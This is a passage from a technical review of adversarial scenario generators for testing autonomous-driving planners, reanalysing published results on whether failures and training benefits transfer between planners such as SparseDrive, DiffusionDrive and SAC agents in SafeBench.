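Other generators depend entirely on adapting scenarios to the planner being tested. *SAGA* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that resembles KING and describes the tested model as replaceable. The paper applies the method to AIM-BEV and to TF++, a planner that uses laser data. In each case, the method follows gradients back through the planner to calculate how the adversary's actions should change, so the resulting scenarios are tailored to that planner. As with KING's results on two planners, high collision rates on both would not be evidence of transfer.

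*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes Nexus, another diffusion-based generator, as steering chosen vehicles towards goals that a person specifies by hand. A researcher who watches how a planner drives and sets the goals to suit it has adapted the scenario to that planner, even without running an optimiser.

### CARS: one adversary against three planners

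In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) train a reactive adversary against one planner using their system, CARS, and then replace the planner without training the adversary further.

At every time step, CARS scores each nearby vehicle on 13 quantities, such as its distance and closing speed, and picks the one most likely to create a conflict. It switches to another vehicle only after that vehicle has ranked first for five steps in a row, which happened in 12% to 16% of runs. A diffusion model then generates the chosen vehicle's acceleration and turning for the next two seconds. The researchers trained this model on recorded traffic and refined it with reinforcement learning that rewarded approaching and hitting the ego vehicle.

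The planner in that training was a diffusion model. The first replacement was a simpler version of it, and the second was CTG, another diffusion model, which Xiao and colleagues call architecturally distinct. The experiment therefore did not test transfer to a rule-based planner, where AdvDiffuser predicts the least similarity.

The main measure is whether the planner is responsible for a collision. After a collision, the program replays the adversary's trajectory unchanged and replaces the planner with a reference driver. This driver follows the planner's path but brakes according to a model from United Nations Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. It reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the program attributes the crash to the planner.

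The attribution rate is then

$$\text{attribution rate} = \frac{\text{collisions that the reference driver avoids}}{\text{all collisions}}$$

The figure was 88.7% for the original planner, 87.8% for the simpler version and 86.0% for CTG. Results with two other reference drivers were similarly steady. Xiao and colleagues conclude that CARS does not depend on the architecture of the planner it trained against.

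The figures do not support such a broad conclusion, because the attribution rate is calculated only from runs that end in a collision. For example, an adversary might make planner A crash in 400 of 1,000 runs and planner B in only 40. If the reference driver avoids 352 of planner A's crashes and 35 of planner B's, the attribution rates are 88% and 87.5%, even though planner B crashes one-tenth as often.

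Something similar may have happened with CARS, on a smaller scale. The supplement gives the number of attributable collisions for each planner, and dividing that number by the attribution rate gives the total.

| Planner | Attributable collisions | Attribution rate | All collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 362 | 88.7% | 408 |
| Simpler diffusion planner | 158 | 87.8% | about 180 |
| CTG | 271 | 86.0% | about 315 |

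If all three planners drove the same number of runs, the collision rate fell by 56% with the simpler planner and by 23% with CTG. The paper does not give the number of runs, so the actual change is unknown. It also does not report how often each planner crashes in ordinary traffic, or how many crashes CARS would cause after training against the replacement planners.

Steady attribution does rule out the possibility that most of the remaining crashes were unavoidable. The same check attributed only 7.3% of STRIVE's collisions to the planner. This is a harsh test of STRIVE, because STRIVE's own filter also accepts solutions that involve steering. Still, the result suggests that some of STRIVE's apparent transfer in other experiments could come from crashes that braking would not prevent.

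Because the reference driver only brakes, it can fail to avoid a collision that a swerve would have prevented. It can also avoid a collision that earlier braking might not have prevented in the test, because the replay fixes the motion of an adversary that was reactive. If the ego vehicle had braked earlier, the live adversary might have adjusted and hit it anyway.

### Scenarios made without a search against the tested planner

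Another approach leaves the planner out of the search, so the scenarios are not fitted to a particular planner. In *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) specify a dangerous situation and then edit the traffic until it matches. They write the specification in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating conditions on measured quantities over time. A language model can draft these conditions from a description in ordinary words.

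For a car ahead that brakes suddenly, the main conditions are:

- The car ahead keeps its original motion for the first 0.8 seconds.
- It then brakes harder than 3.5 metres per second squared for at least one second, starting no later than 2 seconds into the scene.
- If the ego vehicle carried on as before, it would hit the car ahead.

The program begins with a seed, a complete scene in which every vehicle, including the ego vehicle, already has a path. It looks for the smallest change to the attacker's path that meets the conditions:

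$$\min_{\tau}\; d(\tau, \tau_{\text{seed}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho_k(\tau, e_{\text{seed}}) \geq 0 \;\text{ for every condition } k$$

The distance $d$ combines the changes in position and speed. The value $\rho_k$ is positive when condition $k$ holds and increases with the margin. The ego vehicle's path, $e_{\text{seed}}$, is fixed, so the search does not account for how any planner would react.

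The program then fixes the attacker's path and searches for a safe response. The ego vehicle must keep to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable. A braking attack counts as observable once the car ahead has slowed at more than 2 metres per second squared for 0.4 seconds. Because the program plans this response using the attacker's whole future motion, Zeng and colleagues added a simpler check in which the ego vehicle brakes in its lane after the same delay. Braking this way avoided a collision in all 284 valid scenarios from their main comparison and never required more than 2.0 metres per second squared, half the comfortable braking rate of the reference driver in CARS.

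### How the tested planners did

The researchers ran two learned planners, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, on 100 scenarios from nuScenes and 100 from CommonRoad. The CommonRoad scenarios included recorded American highway traffic, and the researchers also ran a simpler reactive planner on them as a reference. They counted an at-fault collision or leaving the drivable area as a failure, and they did not adapt the scenarios to any planner.

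| Collection | Planner | Failures on seeds | Failures on edited scenes | Rise in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Diffusion Planner | 0% | 6% | 5 (2 to 10) |
| nuScenes | Flow Planner | 2% | 17% | 15 (9 to 21) |
| CommonRoad | Diffusion Planner | 3% | 13% | 10 (3 to 18) |
| CommonRoad | Flow Planner | 4% | 18% | 15 (5 to 25) |
| CommonRoad | Reactive planner | 1% | 8% | 7 (2 to 12) |

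All five intervals are above zero, which is better evidence than AdvDiffuser provides for most of its methods. One set of scenarios can raise the failure rates of several planners without a search for those planners' weaknesses, so in practice a developer can use one set of tests for several planners. On nuScenes this is not transfer in the strict sense, because the seeds came from a traffic model and there was no source planner.

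The default scenarios are mild. In the nuScenes cases with a braking car ahead, the ego vehicle needed a median deceleration of only 0.5 metres per second squared to avoid the crash. Zeng and colleagues therefore made a harder version, in which the car ahead brakes to a stop. Under the specification's cautious formula, the ego vehicle would need to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared to stop behind it. The median deceleration actually needed to avoid contact on nuScenes was lower, at 2.0 metres per second squared.

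They compared the harder and default versions of the same cases.

| Collection | Planner | Default | Harder | Rise in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonRoad, 82 cases | Flow Planner | 14% | 57% | 43 (32 to 52) |
| CommonRoad, 82 cases | Diffusion Planner | 9% | 28% | 20 (11 to 29) |
| nuScenes, 64 cases | Flow Planner | 13% | 42% | 29 (18 to 38) |
| nuScenes, 64 cases | Diffusion Planner | 8% | 11% | 3 (0 to 6) |

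The lower figure in each pair is the failure rate on the default attacks, so the rises measure the effect of making the attack harder. The full effect compared with the unedited seeds would be larger. On CommonRoad, the default braking attacks had already raised Diffusion Planner's failure rate by 12 points (4 to 22) over its rate on the seeds, and Flow Planner's by 17 points (3 to 29).

On nuScenes, the harder attack raised the failure rate by 29 percentage points for Flow Planner but only 3 for Diffusion Planner. With the default version, the two planners had similar failure rates, 13% and 8%. How well a scenario appears to transfer can therefore depend on its severity.

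The increase in failures also depends on the type of attack. On nuScenes, Diffusion Planner's failure rate rose by 20 points in 11 scenarios with a crossing pedestrian or cyclist, but by only 2 points in the default cut-ins. The interval for the 20-point increase is wide, from −2 to 57. In a harder cut-in, where the attacker stops after changing lane, Diffusion Planner's failure rate rose from 2% to 15% and Flow Planner's from 9% to 58%. The paper reports rates for each planner but not how often both failed in the same scenario, so it is unclear how far their weaknesses overlap.

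### Whose path did the attack use?

The CommonRoad scenarios are less independent of the tested planners than those from nuScenes. In the CommonRoad scenarios, the ego vehicle's seed path is the plan Diffusion Planner makes once at the start of the scene. The attack targets that path, though the search doesn't use the planner's reactions. The researchers also dropped every scene in which this plan was already unsafe, which helps to explain Diffusion Planner's low failure rate on the seeds.

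Diffusion Planner did better than Flow Planner on both nuScenes and CommonRoad. It should have done worse on CommonRoad if a good match to the planned path were the deciding factor.

Zeng and colleagues also built scenarios from the plans of a different, sampling-based planner. In these scenarios, the two learned planners' failure rates were 7 and 18 points higher than on the seeds, compared with 10 and 15 points higher when the attacks used Diffusion Planner's plan. Assuming the paper lists Diffusion Planner first, as it does elsewhere, that planner's failure rate rose slightly more under attacks on its own plan. The two sets cover different scenes and the uncertainty is several points either way, so this is at most weak evidence of a planner-specific effect.

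A scenario generated without the tested planner may not be a useful test of it. Li and colleagues' method, OMEGA, generates the ego vehicle and its attacker together and treats them as opponents in a game. It produces five times as many moments in which the vehicles are less than three seconds from a collision. But the ego vehicle in those near misses is generated, and a real planner might avoid the situation or crash. Finding out requires running the planner in the finished scene, as Zeng and colleagues did.

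### Retrained planners as new targets

Retraining also changes the planner being attacked, so failures can fall even if the planner has learned nothing from the attacks, as the KING experiment showed. Zeng and colleagues included controls for this. They retrained Diffusion Planner several times and tested each version on 616 new scenarios that had already been difficult for the published planner or for a version retrained only on its original data.

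The version retrained on its original data failed in 36.8% of them. Adding the unedited seeds to the training data raised the failure rate to 40.5%, while adding the edited scenarios instead lowered it to 34.0%. The 6.5-point improvement over the unedited seeds (interval 4.5 to 9.4) therefore came from the attacks and the responses to them.

The benefit extended to attacks from a different generator, but it was small. On 640 of those scenarios, the failure rate fell from 55.3% with the original data to 53.4% with the edited scenarios. The failure rate fell further, to 46.5%, when the researchers kept the same attacks but changed the example responses so that the ego vehicle left a 1.5-second gap.

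## Do failures carry over between camera-based end-to-end planners?

A camera-based end-to-end planner works from images, unlike the planners in the closed-loop tests above, so testing one requires video of the altered scene as well as the altered trajectory. That video is slow to produce, which limits how researchers can search for failures.

Two papers on camera-based end-to-end planners seem to disagree about transfer. *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, released in 2025 and presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) reports that failures often transfer between planners. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, October 2026) concludes that useful training scenes are specific to one planner. Both papers test SparseDrive, which scores candidate paths, and DiffusionDrive,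 which refines its candidates with a short diffusion process before choosing one.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues counted scenes in which two planners both fail. Seyam and colleagues measured how much a planner improves after training on scenes generated against a different one. Neither group optimised a scenario against one camera-based planner and then checked whether it made another crash, which would be the most direct test.

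### How Challenger makes its videos

*Challenger* starts from the 150 validation scenes in nuScenes, each 20 seconds long. In each scene, it picks up to ten vehicles that come near the ego vehicle and tries them as adversaries, while all other traffic moves as recorded.

A diffusion model trained on ordinary driving generates a batch of paths for the adversary. Since a real car might not manage the turns, the program simulates a vehicle trying to follow each path and scores its motion. It then resamples the batch in favour of the better paths, adds noise, and uses the diffusion model to turn the noisy paths back into plausible driving. After five rounds, it keeps the best path and plans the next stretch.

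Lower scores are better, and the score is

$$S = 5\,R + 10\,C + D$$

Here $R$ is a penalty for leaving the road, $C$ is a penalty for hitting any vehicle, including the ego vehicle, and $D$ is the distance to the ego vehicle, rescaled from 0 to 1. The ego vehicle follows its recorded path throughout. The search therefore looks for an adversary that passes close to where the human driver went without hitting the ego vehicle.

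This search does not use a planner. Xu and colleagues considered scoring each candidate by whether it made a planner fail, but judged this impractical because they would have had to render video for every candidate. The abstract of the 2025 version nevertheless describes "adversarial behaviors discovered for one model" as often transferring to others, so readers might think the search attacked a particular planner.

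The program discards a scene if the adversary hits anything or if the recorded ego path is no longer safe. It ranks the remaining scenes by how closely the adversary approaches and renders the top ones as video from six cameras. The finished set has 156 scenes. A typical scene takes about 14 minutes to make on a server with four graphics processors, and rendering accounts for nearly half of that.

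### What the transfer test counted

Xu and colleagues ran four planners on these videos: SparseDrive, DiffusionDrive, and the older UniAD and VAD. Each planner receives the camera images and plans the next three seconds. The 156 scenes contain 6,115 samples, about 39 per scene, and each planner makes a new plan at every sample.

All four planners did much worse on the adversarial scenes. Their average collision rates were between 0.16% and 0.37% of samples on the original nuScenes scenes put through the same renderer, and between 1.0% and 7.1% on the adversarial scenes. The renderer alone therefore explains little of the increase.

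A small experiment with UniAD also suggests that the adversary's path matters more than merely having moved a vehicle. On 20 scenes, the full method produced a collision rate of 6.17%. Without the scoring step, the rate was 0.13%; the adversary still drove plausibly, but nothing directed it towards the ego vehicle. This second condition is close to a control with unoptimised changes, which most transfer experiments lack, but Xu and colleagues ran it on only one planner.

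The transfer test ran three planners on only the scenes in which the fourth had failed. A planner failed a scene if its plan collided with something in at least one sample. These are the failure rates, in per cent.

| Scenes in which this planner failed | Target: UniAD | Target: VAD | Target: SparseDrive | Target: DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 81.5 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
| VAD | 68.8 | – | 58.3 | 58.3 |
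| SparseDrive | 44.7 | 59.6 | – | 85.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 51.0 | 56.0 | 80.0 | – |

Xu and colleagues take these rates as a sign that current planners may share vulnerabilities. But counting a scene as a failure after a single collision can produce a high rate per scene even when the rate per sample is low. SparseDrive's plans collided in 2.43% of the adversarial samples over the full three seconds. If collisions happened independently at that rate, a scene with 39 samples would contain at least one collision about 62% of the time. Successive plans overlap, so the samples are not independent and this figure is only an illustration.

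The test is also open-loop, which Xu and colleagues list as a key limitation. Because the planner doesn't control the car, one that would have dropped back early to let the adversary in is beside it again half a second later. However, the planner's errors also never build up, so closed-loop results could be better or worse.

The table also has no baseline, because the paper gives each planner's collision rate per sample on all 156 scenes but not the share of those scenes in which the planner fails at least once.

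### Recovering the missing baseline

The twelve percentages are enough to work out most of the missing information. On scenes in which DiffusionDrive failed, the other planners' failure rates were 51.0%, 56.0% and 80.0%. The smallest number of scenes that gives all three rates after rounding is 100, with 51, 56 and 80 failures, and the next is 200.

If DiffusionDrive failed in 100 scenes and all the selections came from one pool, the other rates imply that UniAD failed in 81, VAD in 96 and SparseDrive in 94. The remaining figures are consistent with these counts for every pair of planners. For example, the number of scenes in which both UniAD and VAD failed must be the same whichever of the two was used for the selection, and both percentages give 66.

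The paper does not state the size of the pool for this experiment. The only full adversarial set it describes has 156 scenes. If that was the pool, UniAD failed in 51.9% of all scenes, VAD in 61.5%, SparseDrive in 60.3% and DiffusionDrive in 64.1%. The next table shows each target's failure rate on the selected scenes minus its rate on the whole set, in percentage points. These figures are calculated here and do not appear in the paper.

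| Scenes in which this planner failed | Target: UniAD | Target: VAD | Target: SparseDrive | Target: DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | +19.9 | −8.4 | −1.1 |
| VAD | +16.8 | – | −1.9 | −5.8 |
| SparseDrive | −7.2 | −2.0 | – | +21.0 |
| DiffusionDrive | −0.9 | −5.5 | +19.7 | – |

On this reading, failures are strongly linked within two pairs of planners but not between the pairs. DiffusionDrive failed in 80 of the 94 scenes where SparseDrive failed, but in only 20 of the other 62. UniAD and VAD show a similar link. But SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive were no more likely to fail in scenes where UniAD failed than in other scenes, so the 63% transfer rate from UniAD to DiffusionDrive is just DiffusionDrive's usual failure rate on these videos.

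With a larger pool of 300 scenes, the baselines would be between 27% and 33%, and all twelve rates would be above them. The same two pairs would still overlap most, because that ranking depends on the counts, not on the size of the pool.

Part of the pairing could also come from how the software counts collisions. Xu and colleagues evaluated each planner with its own default settings. If the code for UniAD and VAD counts borderline contacts differently from the code for the other two, the planners in each pair would appear to fail together more often than they really do.

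All four planners collide far more often on the videos than on ordinary scenes, even though the search did not target any of them. One set of difficult scenes can therefore expose problems in several planners, as Zeng and colleagues also found with their specified attacks. There is less support for the claim that a scene's effect on one planner predicts its effect on another, which appears to hold for some pairs of planners but not others.

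Planners can also make the same kind of mistake in different scenes. Xu and colleagues reviewed some of UniAD's and SparseDrive's failures by hand and sorted them into wrong predictions of the adversary's behavior and unsafe plans made despite a reasonable prediction. In one scene, UniAD predicted that a car overtaking on the right would turn right, and failed to yield. In another, SparseDrive did not predict a U-turn. Wrong predictions were common in both planners, yet their failures overlapped less than those of any other pair in the transfer test.

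### Searching against one planner without rendering

Seyam and colleagues wanted to optimise each scene against a particular camera-based planner, which Xu and colleagues had found impractical. They first checked where the planners go wrong. In *NeuroNCAP*, a closed-loop test with simulated camera images, DiffusionDrive had detected the other road user in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a collision, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. The planners mostly detected the danger but responded badly, so the researchers decided to attack only the planning part.

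Rendering was the obstacle to searching with the real planner. A 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes about 1.4 hours to render on one GPU, and each scene needs around 60 attempts, so searching 50 scenes would have taken roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

Their surrogate planner avoids rendering during the search. An end-to-end planner first converts images into features, which are lists of numbers describing the scene, and a planning head then converts the features into a path. Seyam and colleagues copied each planner's head and froze it, so that nothing in the head could change. In front of it they put an adapter, a small network that produces the features directly from the true positions of the vehicles, the lanes on the map and the ego vehicle's own state. As a formula,

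$$\hat{\pi}(b) = f_{\text{head}}\big(A_{\theta}(b)\big)$$

where $b$ is the description of the scene, $A_{\theta}$ is the adapter and $f_{\text{head}}$ is the copied head. They trained the adapter on nuScenes to match both the features and the final paths of the real planner. It has fewer than a million parameters, compared with about 90 million in each full planner.

The search adjusts the adversary's steering and acceleration at every time step, as KING does, using gradients calculated through the surrogate. It moves the adversary towards the surrogate's planned path and times it so that both vehicles arrive together. The surrogate replans several times during the attack, so the search accounts for the planner's likely reactions.

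A search like this tends to find the same attack repeatedly. To get more variety, the program sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by the angle of approach and the time gap between the vehicles at the meeting point. It keeps the attack in each cell that comes closest to the ego vehicle, then uses the closest of these as the attack for that starting scene.

Next, the program looks for a safe response to each attack. It holds the adversary's motion fixed and searches for a path that stays on the road, avoids everyone else and leaves the largest gap. The ego vehicle cannot react during the first second. The program discards attacks for which no path clears the adversary by 4 metres (15% of them). For the rest, the best escape path becomes the training label, the example of correct driving that the planner learns to copy.

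The search took about 30 processor-hours per planner, and rendering the 50 finished scenes took another 70.

### How well did the attacks reach the real planner?

An attack found with a surrogate must also work on the planner that the surrogate stands in for. Seyam and colleagues first compared surrogates with the real planners on ordinary nuScenes samples. The surrogate for SparseDrive predicted 57% of the real planner's collisions, and the one for DiffusionDrive predicted 54%. When the surrogates predicted a collision, the real planners collided 60% and 67% of the time, respectively. The real planners collided in only about 1.5% of samples, so these predictions were far better than guessing, but the surrogates still missed nearly half of the collisions.

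SparseDrive collided with the adversary in 32 of the 50 rendered attack scenes made against it, and DiffusionDrive in 26 of the 50 made against it. No collision rate is reported for the same scenes before the attack, but the planners' low collision rate on ordinary samples suggests that the attack caused most of these failures.

These figures measure transfer from a surrogate to the real planner it imitates, and both use the same planning head. Earlier work on rendered scenes instead tested transfer from a reconstructed scene to the original one. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) inserted objects into a neural reconstruction of a scene and optimised the objects' surface patterns to mislead a driving policy. The resulting scenarios often worked in the original scene without further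 changes, both in simulation and in the real world, as long as the reconstruction was close enough. The driving policy stayed the same throughout, so this result does not show whether the scenarios would also mislead a second planner.

### Training each planner on the other's scenes

Seyam and colleagues then retrained only the planning head of each planner. They mixed 50 attack scenes, each with its escape path, into the ordinary nuScenes data and repeated the attack scenes until they made up about 14% of the training samples.

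The results were tested in NeuroNCAP, whose scenarios contain a stationary vehicle in the way, an oncoming vehicle, or a vehicle approaching from the side. A vehicle model carries out each plan, and a neural renderer then produces the camera images from the new position.

These are the collision rates, in per cent, averaged over three training runs for the retrained planners.

| Attack scenes used in training | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
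|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Made against SparseDrive | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| Made against DiffusionDrive | 15.7 | 19.2 |

Both planners improved most on their own scenes. SparseDrive's collision rate fell by 15.8 points on its own scenes and by 12.3 points on DiffusionDrive's, about 78% as much. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by 18.3 points on its own scenes but by only 6.7 points on SparseDrive's, 37% as much.

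SparseDrive also improved after training on data that did not target any planner. Its collision rate fell to 17.9% with scripted scenes that put stationary and oncoming vehicles in the ego vehicle's way, and to 19.1% with scenes that followed Challenger's method and used the recorded human path as the label. DiffusionDrive improved much less with the scripted scenes, to 34.3%, and not at all with the Challenger-style ones.

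Seyam and colleagues labeled the scripted scenes differently from the attack scenes, so comparing results from the two mixes the effect of the scenes with the effect of the labels. Another experiment, with DiffusionDrive, helps separate these effects. They kept the scripted scenes but replaced their labels with escape paths from the same solver they used for the attacks, and the collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%.

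That is the same rate DiffusionDrive reached after training on the scenes made against SparseDrive. Scenes from a careful attack on another planner therefore helped DiffusionDrive no more than scenes with a vehicle placed by a script, when both came with a good example of how to escape. The scripted scenes had an advantage because they resembled two of the three kinds of scenario in the test. Even so, training on scenes made against DiffusionDrive itself brought its rate 11.6 points lower.

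Nobody ran the same check on SparseDrive. Its collision rate was slightly lower with DiffusionDrive's scenes (15.7%) than with the scripted ones (17.9%), but the better labels might account for the whole difference. SparseDrive's high retained share may therefore reflect how easily it learns from any dangerous scene more than it reflects weaknesses in common with DiffusionDrive.

### How much of the benefit is specific to the planner?

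Seyam and colleagues attribute the gap between 78% and 37% to the planners, and conclude that targeting matters more for DiffusionDrive. The four collision rates fit another explanation equally well, in which targeting helps both planners by the same amount and DiffusionDrive's set is better training material for any planner. Training on scenes made against a planner could lower its collision rate by an extra 7.55 points, and training on DiffusionDrive's set could lower any planner's rate by an extra 4.05 points. If so, switching to the other set would raise SparseDrive's collision rate by 3.5 points and DiffusionDrive's by 11.6, which are the differences they found.

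One set of scenes per planner is not enough to tell these two explanations apart. The three runs per result don't solve this, because they repeat the training and not the search for scenes. They do show that luck in training is unlikely to explain the pattern, since every run on a planner's own scenes earned a higher NeuroNCAP score than every run on the other planner's scenes. However, DiffusionDrive's collision rate on its own scenes varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

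The sets could also differ by luck. If each planner were equally likely to do better on either set, both would do better on their own set one time in four. But DiffusionDrive's gap of 11.6 points is large to be chance, and the attacks look different. Those against DiffusionDrive are mostly cut-ins and almost never head-on, while those against SparseDrive include cut-ins, head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front. Repeating the search several times for each planner and adding a third planner would make the case much stronger.

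After training on their own scenes, both planners improved most in side collisions, where their scores rose by about 1.5 on a scale that goes up to 5, and less in frontal collisions. The paper doesn't break down the results by collision type for training on the other planner's scenes, so it's unclear whether DiffusionDrive missed most of the gain in one type or a little in each.

Seyam and colleagues describe the measured advantage of a planner's own scenes as a lower bound, because a better surrogate would find failures that theirs missed. This doesn't follow, because both planners might share the missed failures. A better surrogate would then produce scenes that help both, and the advantage would shrink.

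### Why the two results can both be true

In Challenger, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had the most overlap in failures of any pair of planners, yet DiffusionDrive improved little from training on scenes generated against SparseDrive. This suggests that two planners can crash in the same scene but need to learn different things from it. For example, both might hit a car that cuts in, one because it expects the car to stay in its lane and the other because it predicts the cut-in but brakes too late. A training example of harder braking could correct the second planner but do little for the first.

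A planner can also learn from a scene where it doesn't crash. SparseDrive avoided the adversary in 18 of its own 50 scenes, and DiffusionDrive in 24 of its own. Seyam and colleagues kept these scenes in the training data because the escape path still leaves a wider, safer margin than the planner did. So the size of a shared benefit doesn't prove whether two planners fail in the same scenes.

Xu and colleagues selected their scenes, whereas Seyam and colleagues optimised theirs against one planner. The overlap between SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive in Challenger therefore doesn't predict how often either would crash in a scene optimised against the other.

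Testing whether failures carry over between SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive would take little extra work. The 100 attack scenes already exist as video, and Seyam and colleagues plan to release them. The researchers report how often each original planner collides in its own 50 scenes, but not in the other planner's 50. Running each planner on the other's scenes would supply the two missing collision rates, and running it on the unaltered versions of those scenes would supply the baselines.

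If DiffusionDrive crashed about as often in SparseDrive's scenes as in its own, the attacks would transfer well and only the training benefit would be specific to the planner. If it rarely crashed there, the attacks would also be specific to the planner, and the small training benefit would be less surprising. Either result would be open-loop, because a finished video cannot change when the planner steers away. A closed-loop test would require rebuilding the attacks in a simulator like NeuroNCAP.

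### Changing the image instead of the traffic

An attacker can also alter the camera image instead of the traffic. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) optimised faint pixel patterns that make a planner choose an unsafe path. They made one pattern against each of four planners, added it to every frame from one camera, and tested it unchanged on the other three planners.

The patterns had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture. They had some effect within one family of planners that share an image-processing network and image preparation steps. The experiment included DiffusionDrive but not SparseDrive, so it cannot confirm or contradict the overlap in Challenger.

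Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the poor transfer partly to image size. DiffusionDrive shrinks the camera images more than the other planners do, so a pattern tuned to one resolution changes when another planner resizes the image. A car that cuts in front is visible at either resolution, so these results are a poor guide to whether dangerous traffic transfers.

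## Can one set of adversarial scenarios compare many planners fairly?

Researchers who find scenarios that make one planner fail can publish them as a shared test for other planners. How planners rank on that test depends partly on which planner's failures it includes.

For example, suppose planners A and B drive through the same 1,000 scenarios. Each fails 100 of them, including 30 that both fail. The planners are equally good overall, but A passes none of a test set made from its own failures, while B passes 70% of it. A test set made from B's failures reverses the ranking.

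| Test set | A passes | B passes |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 scenarios | 90% | 90% |
| A's 100 failures | 0% | 70% |
| B's 100 failures | 70% | 0% |
| The 170 scenarios in which either fails | 41% | 41% |

This is selection bias. If $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the sets of scenarios in which A and B fail, B's failure rate on A's test set is

$$\frac{|F_A \cap F_B|}{|F_A|} = \frac{30}{100}$$

B's total number of failures does not appear in the formula. If B failed in 200 of the 1,000 scenarios but shared only 30 of those failures with A, it would fail twice as often as A overall and still pass 70% of A's test.

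### How SafeBench chose its scenarios

*SafeBench* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) presents a benchmark for comparing scenario generators and driving agents in the CARLA simulator. It covers eight types of dangerous situation, taken from a list of common pre-crash situations by NHTSA, the US road safety agency. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist appears from behind an obstacle. In another, a crossing car runs a red light. Each type has ten routes with different surroundings and road layouts.

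Four generators fill in the details:

- Learning-to-Collide uses reinforcement learning to adjust where the other road users start.
- AdvSim's method alters their paths with Bayesian optimisation.
- Carla Scenario Generator applies hand-written rules and tries a grid of values for each setting.
- Adversarial Trajectory Optimization also searches for dangerous paths, but under constraints based on knowledge of traffic.

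The driving agents are trained by reinforcement learning, and each is named after its training algorithm (DDPG, SAC, TD3 or PPO). In the basic version, an agent receives only four numbers: its distance to the next waypoint, its speed, its turning rate and a signal for a vehicle in front. Other versions add route directions, an overhead image or a front camera image.

Some of the generators need an agent to search against, so Xu and colleagues trained a surrogate with SAC on ordinary traffic. The surrogate had the basic input and differed from the benchmark's SAC agent only in its random seed.

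The generators produced 3,140 scenarios. The researchers ran the four basic agents on all of them, kept the 2,352 scenarios in which at least two agents crashed, and ranked the same four agents on those scenarios.

| Generator | Scenarios that crashed the surrogate | Scenarios that crashed at least two of the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| AdvSim's method | 62.0% | 73.1% |
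| Carla Scenario Generator | 67.0% | 85.5% |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 73.4% | 82.1% |

Xu and colleagues use the last column to measure how well scenarios transfer, and conclude that Carla Scenario Generator does best. They say its scenarios cause collisions in "other unseen" agents, although one of the four is nearly a copy of the surrogate.

A scenario can also count as transferring here even if it never crashed the surrogate. All of Carla Scenario Generator's lane-changing scenarios crashed at least two of the tested agents, though only 32% had crashed the surrogate. These agents may simply be bad at changing lanes.

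The share of scenarios that pass the selection varies widely by type of situation. Across the four generators, 778 of the 780 scenarios that involve changing lanes or driving around a blocked lane caused at least two agents to crash, compared with only 164 of the 400 in which a pedestrian or cyclist appeared while the ego vehicle was turning. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the attacks, because the published results for ordinary traffic are averages over all eight types.

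### Which agents does the selection favour?

These are the results for the four basic agents. The overall score combines ten measures, including collisions, route completion and smoothness. Higher scores are better.

| Agent | Score in ordinary traffic | Score in selected scenarios | Collision rate in selected scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 78.0% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 82.9% |
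| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 78.3% |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 60.3% |

SAC has the best score in ordinary traffic and the worst in the selected scenarios. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between the two kinds of driving. But DDPG doesn't fit that interpretation, because it scores lowest in ordinary traffic and almost lowest in the selected scenarios. SAC may also have done badly in the selected scenarios because some of the searches for them ran against an almost identical agent.

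Keeping only the scenarios in which at least two agents crash can also distort the ranking. Suppose four agents each crash in 100 of 1,000 scenarios. Three of them are similar and crash in the same 80 scenarios, and each also crashes in 20 where no other agent does. The fourth crashes in 10 of the 80 shared scenarios and in 90 where no other agent does. Only the 80 shared scenarios are kept, so the three similar agents have a crash rate of 100% and the fourth has 12.5%, although all four crash equally often across all 1,000.

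PPO could be in the fourth agent's position here. DDPG, SAC and TD3 are off-policy methods, so they can learn from stored experience, while PPO learns from its current behaviour.

The agents with richer inputs were not used to select the scenarios, so their results partly test whether the selection caused PPO's lead. With an overhead image, PPO crashed in 41.6% of the selected scenarios and SAC in 78.2%. With a camera, the rates were 60.0% and 82.9%. With route directions, PPO crashed more often than SAC, at 73.9% compared with 67.6%. PPO's lead is therefore probably not just a product of the selection, but it does depend on the input. The test is not fully independent, because these agents share their training algorithms, reward function and training town with the agents used to select the scenarios.

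### What an average over agents hides

ChatScene, a 2024 generator, uses a language model to describe dangerous behaviour, then turns the descriptions into simulator code. The ChatScene paper compares it with SafeBench's four generators and reports collision rates separately for three agents. These are the rates in per cent, with averages calculated for this report.

| Generator | SAC | PPO | TD3 | Average |
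|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning-to-Collide | 64.2 | 36.3 | 74.6 | 58.4 |
| AdvSim's method | 59.9 | 67.5 | 48.4 | 58.6 |
| Carla Scenario Generator | 72.5 | 57.9 | 72.6 | 67.7 |
| Adversarial Trajectory Optimization | 81.4 | 31.0 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
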